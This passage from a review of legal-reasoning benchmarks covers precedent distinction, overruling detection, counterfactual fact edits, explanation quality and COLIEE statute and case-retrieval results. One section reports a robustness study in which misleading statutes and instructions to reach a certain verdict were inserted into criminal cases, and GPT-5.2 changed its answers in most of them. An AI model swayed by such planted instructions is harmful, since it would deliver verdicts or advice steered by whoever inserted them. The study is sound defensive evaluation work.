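In the first task, the models had to list the distinctions. In the second, they received one distinction and a diagram of the CATO hierarchy, and had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise the distinction and whether the other side could downplay it. In the bakery example, the supermarket can emphasise the missing agreement because nothing else shows that it had to keep the recipe secret. If the bakery had stamped the recipe "confidential", it could downplay the difference, since the stamp serves the same purpose as an agreement. A fact with only a weak link to a concern doesn't count if the other side has a fact with a strong link to the same concern.

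The third task was to find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay. A program computed the correct answers from these rules.

| Task | Accuracy of the reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% for every model |
| Judge one distinction | 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92.1% (GPT-5) |
| Find all significant distinctions | 11.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 34.0% (Qwen3) |

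The perfect scores on the first task are weak evidence of legal reasoning, because a model only had to compare two short lists and check which side each factor favoured.

The low scores on the third task partly reflect strict scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every significant distinction and no others, so small error rates compound. Suppose a pair has four distinctions, as in the example the paper analyses, and a model judges each one as accurately as in the second task. Qwen3, at 78.7%, would get all four right 0.787<sup>4</sup> = 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. GPT-5, at 92.1%, would get them all right 72% of the time, yet no model scored above 34%. Compounding therefore explains most of the drop in Qwen3's score but not in GPT-5's. GPT-5 seems to have made more errors when it had to organise the whole analysis itself.

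Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. A version of Qwen3 that answers without it scored 30.0% on the second task and zero on the third. Zhang, Gray and colleagues also found that models produced longer reasoning when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The researchers suggest that models may get stuck in unproductive loops, but hard questions would produce the same pattern because they take longer and cause more mistakes.

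The test is narrower than a lawyer's work because the models did not have to read a judgment or work out which factors it contained. The definition of "significant" is also artificial, since a judge may find a difference decisive even when the other side has a plausible way to downplay it. All the models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Authority and overruling

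Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested the last step on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of a decision (median length 17,607 words) that expressly overruled an earlier one, and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%. Some wrong answers were incomplete. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, and a model that named only one got no credit.

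GPT-5 was right on 82% of the pairs decided since 1954 but on only 6 of the 17 decided before 1882. Although 17 pairs is a small sample, the gap is too large to be mostly chance. Older opinions use different language and citation styles, and models have probably seen less discussion of them.

The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 answered correctly for 75.4% of the pairs and answered no for 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for only 42.4%, and answered "unknown" for 131 pairs. Yet Gemini had named the right case on its own far more often than that, so much of the problem must be how readily it commits to an answer. Both models scored 100% when the question was reversed, but the correct answer was then always "false", so a program that always answered "false" would also have scored 100%.

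*LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks, includes an easier task in which a model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) covers more of the ways later courts treat a precedent.

Four models took part in both 2025 studies, and their results do not line up.

| Model | Judges one distinction correctly | Names the overruled case or cases |
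|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Between 64.8% and 92.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 78.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 33.5% |

Qwen3's 2.1% is so low that a technical fault seems possible. If the figure is valid, even two direct tests of reasoning from precedent can rank the same models differently, so one retrieval score could hardly substitute for both.

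*Judge AI* (2026) is more encouraging, as it found that language models do respond to a relevant precedent when given one. The models acted as appeal judges while the researchers varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. In all but one of the models and settings in the later tests, the precedent affected the decision much more than sympathy did.

### Changing a decisive fact

A system that understands why two cases are alike should change its answer when a decisive fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. No published study seems to have tested this by changing such facts and measuring how a case-retrieval system's ranking changed.

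Liu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They replaced the names of criminal charges with a placeholder in both queries and candidates, then ranked the cases again. On LeCaRDv2, the scores of their five main systems changed little, ranging from a gain of 0.06 points to a loss of 0.33. The facts and statutes could still indicate the charge, so the systems may still have used it. The correct ranking also stayed the same, so the test could not show whether a system's ranking changes when the law requires a different one.

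The bakery example suggests a test for CAIL2019-SCM systems. Let the new case be A, the cake case B and the valve case C. If similarity depends on the decisive fact, C is the right answer when the supermarket "rejected" the agreement, and B is right when that word is changed to "signed". A system that relies on shared words would choose B both times and score 50%.

COLIEE would need a different design because a judge may cite the cake case in both versions, following it in one and distinguishing it in the other. The query would have to specify which side the lawyer represents.

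Researchers have run such tests on the prediction of applicable statutes. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) edited Chinese criminal cases, for instance turning an intentional act into a negligent one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer when it should and 0.69 for naming the right statutes after the edit. The first score includes changes to another wrong answer.

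They also inserted misleading material that should have made no difference, such as irrelevant statutes or instructions to reach a certain verdict. GPT-5.2 kept exactly the same set of statutes only 5.7% of the time. It therefore changed its answer more often after these insertions than after the factual edits that should have changed it, although only the insertions were designed to sway the model. The 0.74 alone would have looked like good evidence of legal sensitivity.

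Chen and colleagues built LexGuard, a system in which two language-model agents argue for the prosecution and the defence, and a logic program checks whether the conditions of each statute are met. LexGuard raised the change score to 0.84 and the share of unchanged answers under attack to 26%, which is still low.

Other datasets contain pairs that could be turned into a ranking test. *PROSE* (2026) starts from 20,055 Chinese criminal cases and adds versions in which one decisive condition is missing, so the facts no longer establish the charge. Experts checked the results. *RLJP* (2025) instead uses vector similarity to find real cases with very similar facts but different outcomes. The real cases are more natural, but they may differ in several ways at once.

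*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a test of whether a model relies on a precedent's name. The test replaces the name with "Doe v. Roe", leaves the surrounding text unchanged, and checks whether the model still chooses the same holding from five options. If the choice changes, the model was probably using what it remembered about the case.

### Do experts accept the explanations?

A system could also show its reasoning by explaining why it matched two cases. *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 5,000 pairs of Chinese cases for training and testing such explanations. Annotators marked each important sentence as a key circumstance, an element of the crime or the focus of the dispute, and linked corresponding sentences in the two cases. They then labelled the pair as matched, partially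 matched or mismatched, and wrote down why.

In one pair, both defendants had forged identity cards. One of them had also arranged for others to smuggle him across a border, and the parties disagreed about whether he had committed a joint crime. The annotators called this a partial match because the elements of the forgery were alike but only one case had a dispute. A CAIL2019-SCM label cannot record a partial match or the reasons for it.

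Yu and colleagues report that their system, IOT-Match, beat earlier ones at matching cases, identifying important sentences and generating explanations. This is some evidence that these abilities can improve together. But agreement with the annotators' sentences and explanations is a weaker test than having a lawyer check whether a new explanation is sound.

Lawyers have carried out such checks mostly on explanations of how courts decide cases, rather than why a search returned them. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), one expert marked the passages that supported the outcomes of ten European human rights cases. A second expert then assessed those passages and the ones chosen by two automatic methods. The experts disagreed with the methods' choices. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three senior law students compared models' reasoning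 in 22 cases with the court's own, and three language models graded the reasoning using the same protocol.

Experts also disagree about how a judge's own argument fits together. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) had two trained law students map the arguments in US tax opinions. On ten opinions that both mapped, the students agreed fairly well about which passages stated facts, rules or conclusions, but much less about which passage directly supported which (kappa of 0.02 to 0.12 under strict matching). Under looser matching, kappa was 0.36 for direct support and 0.59 for whether one passage supported another through any number of steps.

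An answer key for legal reasoning would therefore need to accept several ways of setting out the same argument. A test that required one exact chain of steps could mark a sound explanation as wrong.

### Answering from supplied statutes

In COLIEE's Task 4, a system receives a statement from the Japanese bar examination and the relevant articles of the Civil Code, and answers yes or no. Alshehri and colleagues won in 2026 with a combination of language models that answered 79 of 82 questions correctly (96.3%). Guessing would get about half right. The rules allowed only models released before 15 July 2025, which presumably excluded models trained on the answers.

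Suppose the statement is "A 16-year-old needs her parents' consent to accept a gift without conditions". Article 5 of the Civil Code requires a minor to have consent for legal acts but exempts acts that only give her a right, so the answer is no. This is legal reasoning because the system has to apply a rule and identify that an exception covers the facts.

It leaves out most of what makes precedent difficult. The article already states a general rule, so there is no ratio to extract. Its authority is not in question, and no opposing case needs distinguishing. The organisers also choose the relevant articles in advance.

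Choosing the right rule can be much harder than applying it. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on criminal cases to which at least one of a group of easily confused statutes applied, such as those on theft and fraud. The model named exactly the right statutes in that group only 58.6% of the time. This figure and the 96.3% come from different countries and different kinds of question, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

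In COLIEE's Task 3, systems have to find the relevant articles before they answer. The 2026 winner still got 78 of 82 questions right (95.1%), but it had to search only 725 articles of one code, and a bar examination statement usually concerns a specific rule. In COLIEE's case-retrieval task, a query may raise several issues, and the system has to search 1,848 long judgments.

### Has anyone tested the same systems on both?

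COLIEE comes close to allowing this comparison, because many teams enter several tasks. In 2026, NOWJ won both Task 1 and Task 3, while Alshehri and colleagues came first in Task 4 and 11th in Task 1. But both teams built separate systems for different tasks, so their results are better evidence about the teams than about whether a system that does well at one task also does well at another.

*CaseFacts* (2026), by Putta, Devasier and Li, provides a dataset that can be used to test both finding relevant cases and judging legal claims. It contains 6,294 everyday claims about US Supreme Court law, each labelled as supported, refuted or overruled. However, the researchers used different kinds of model for the two tasks. They trained embedding models for retrieval and prompted language models to judge the claims.

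In *Logic Rules as Explanations for Legal Case Retrieval*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that the system they tested ranked cases better than earlier systems and gave faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect how it actually reached its results. Such explanations are valuable, but the results could still rest on poor legal reasoning.

Some evidence also suggests that a ranker can have a higher overall retrieval score yet be worse at finding useful analogies between different crimes. Liu and colleagues found that 42.3% of the relevant candidates in LeCaRD involved a different charge from the query. For example, a theft may be paired with a robbery that began as a theft but became a robbery when the thief used violence to escape. KELLER, the best ranker they tested on LeCaRD, had a much higher overall score than BM25. It placed 65.9% of the relevant cases with the same charge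 in its top ten, compared with 36.8% for BM25, but only 26.4% of those with a different charge, compared with 37.6% for BM25.

KELLER could detect these analogies to some extent. When Liu and colleagues compared only candidates whose charges differed from the query's, KELLER ranked them about as well as a language model given the facts. But it placed most of them below cases with the same charge as the query. The researchers extracted the charges automatically, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

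*A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026) describes a reranker for Indian cases that is closer to the legal standard than most, because it compares the facts of the new case with the ratio of each candidate. It did well on labels generated by the language model Gemini but scored below BM25 in the official evaluation. The reranker may have learned to reproduce Gemini's labels, or matching facts to ratio may not help predict the official ones. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. According to the same study, an irrelevant case can also have the same facts as the query.

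Without a direct comparison, it is unknown whether raising a system's COLIEE score also improves its ability to reason from precedent. It is also unknown whether systems fail at retrieval and reasoning on the same cases, which would suggest a common cause. A comparison would need many systems. Even with one from each of the 22 teams that entered Task 1 in 2026, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

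### Is it enough to find the candidates?

A defender of retrieval benchmarks could reply that a search system doesn't have to reason, because it only has to supply candidate cases and a lawyer or a more capable model can decide which ones matter.

The statute tasks support this view. Alshehri and colleagues retrieved most of the relevant articles in Task 3, with recall between 0.94 and 0.98, but answered only 79.3% of the questions correctly. When they kept the retrieved articles and replaced the model and prompt that produced the answers, accuracy rose to 91.5%. Finding the law and applying it were separate problems, and most of the errors came from applying it.

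The results for case law are less favourable. The 2026 Task 1 winner's first search found 84.6% of the noticed cases in its top 200 results, and a later reader given only those results cannot recover the rest. If the misses were spread evenly, the search would find all four noticed cases for only about half of the queries that have four (0.846<sup>4</sup> = 0.51). The misses are probably uneven, because a search based on similarity is most likely to miss a case that a judge cited for a general rule from another area of law.

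Two hundred judgments of median length also come to roughly 700,000 words, which would take a lawyer about 46 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A language model can read them much faster, but irrelevant candidates can make its answers worse. A vote among nine models in the winning Task 4 system answered only 86.6% of the Task 3 questions correctly, and Alshehri and colleagues say that irrelevant articles in the search results confused the weaker models.

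Supplying precedents also does not guarantee a good argument. *NyayaRAG* (2025) tested explanations of Indian judgments that models generated from different combinations of material. Explanations based on the full case text, statutes and precedents were competitive with the best, but they were comparatively poor when a summary of the facts replaced the full text. An expert evaluation gave broadly similar results. The precedents did not make up for the missing detail about the case, although the full text may also have revealed more of the court's reasoning.

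*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests the second half of this division of labour by giving a language model a set of retrieved cases and asking which are pertinent. The model must separate leading authorities from cases that only look similar. Researchers could test both halves together by giving the same model candidate lists from a high-scoring and a low-scoring search system and having lawyers grade the arguments it writes from each. If the grades hardly differed, the gap between the two retrieval scores would matter little in practice.
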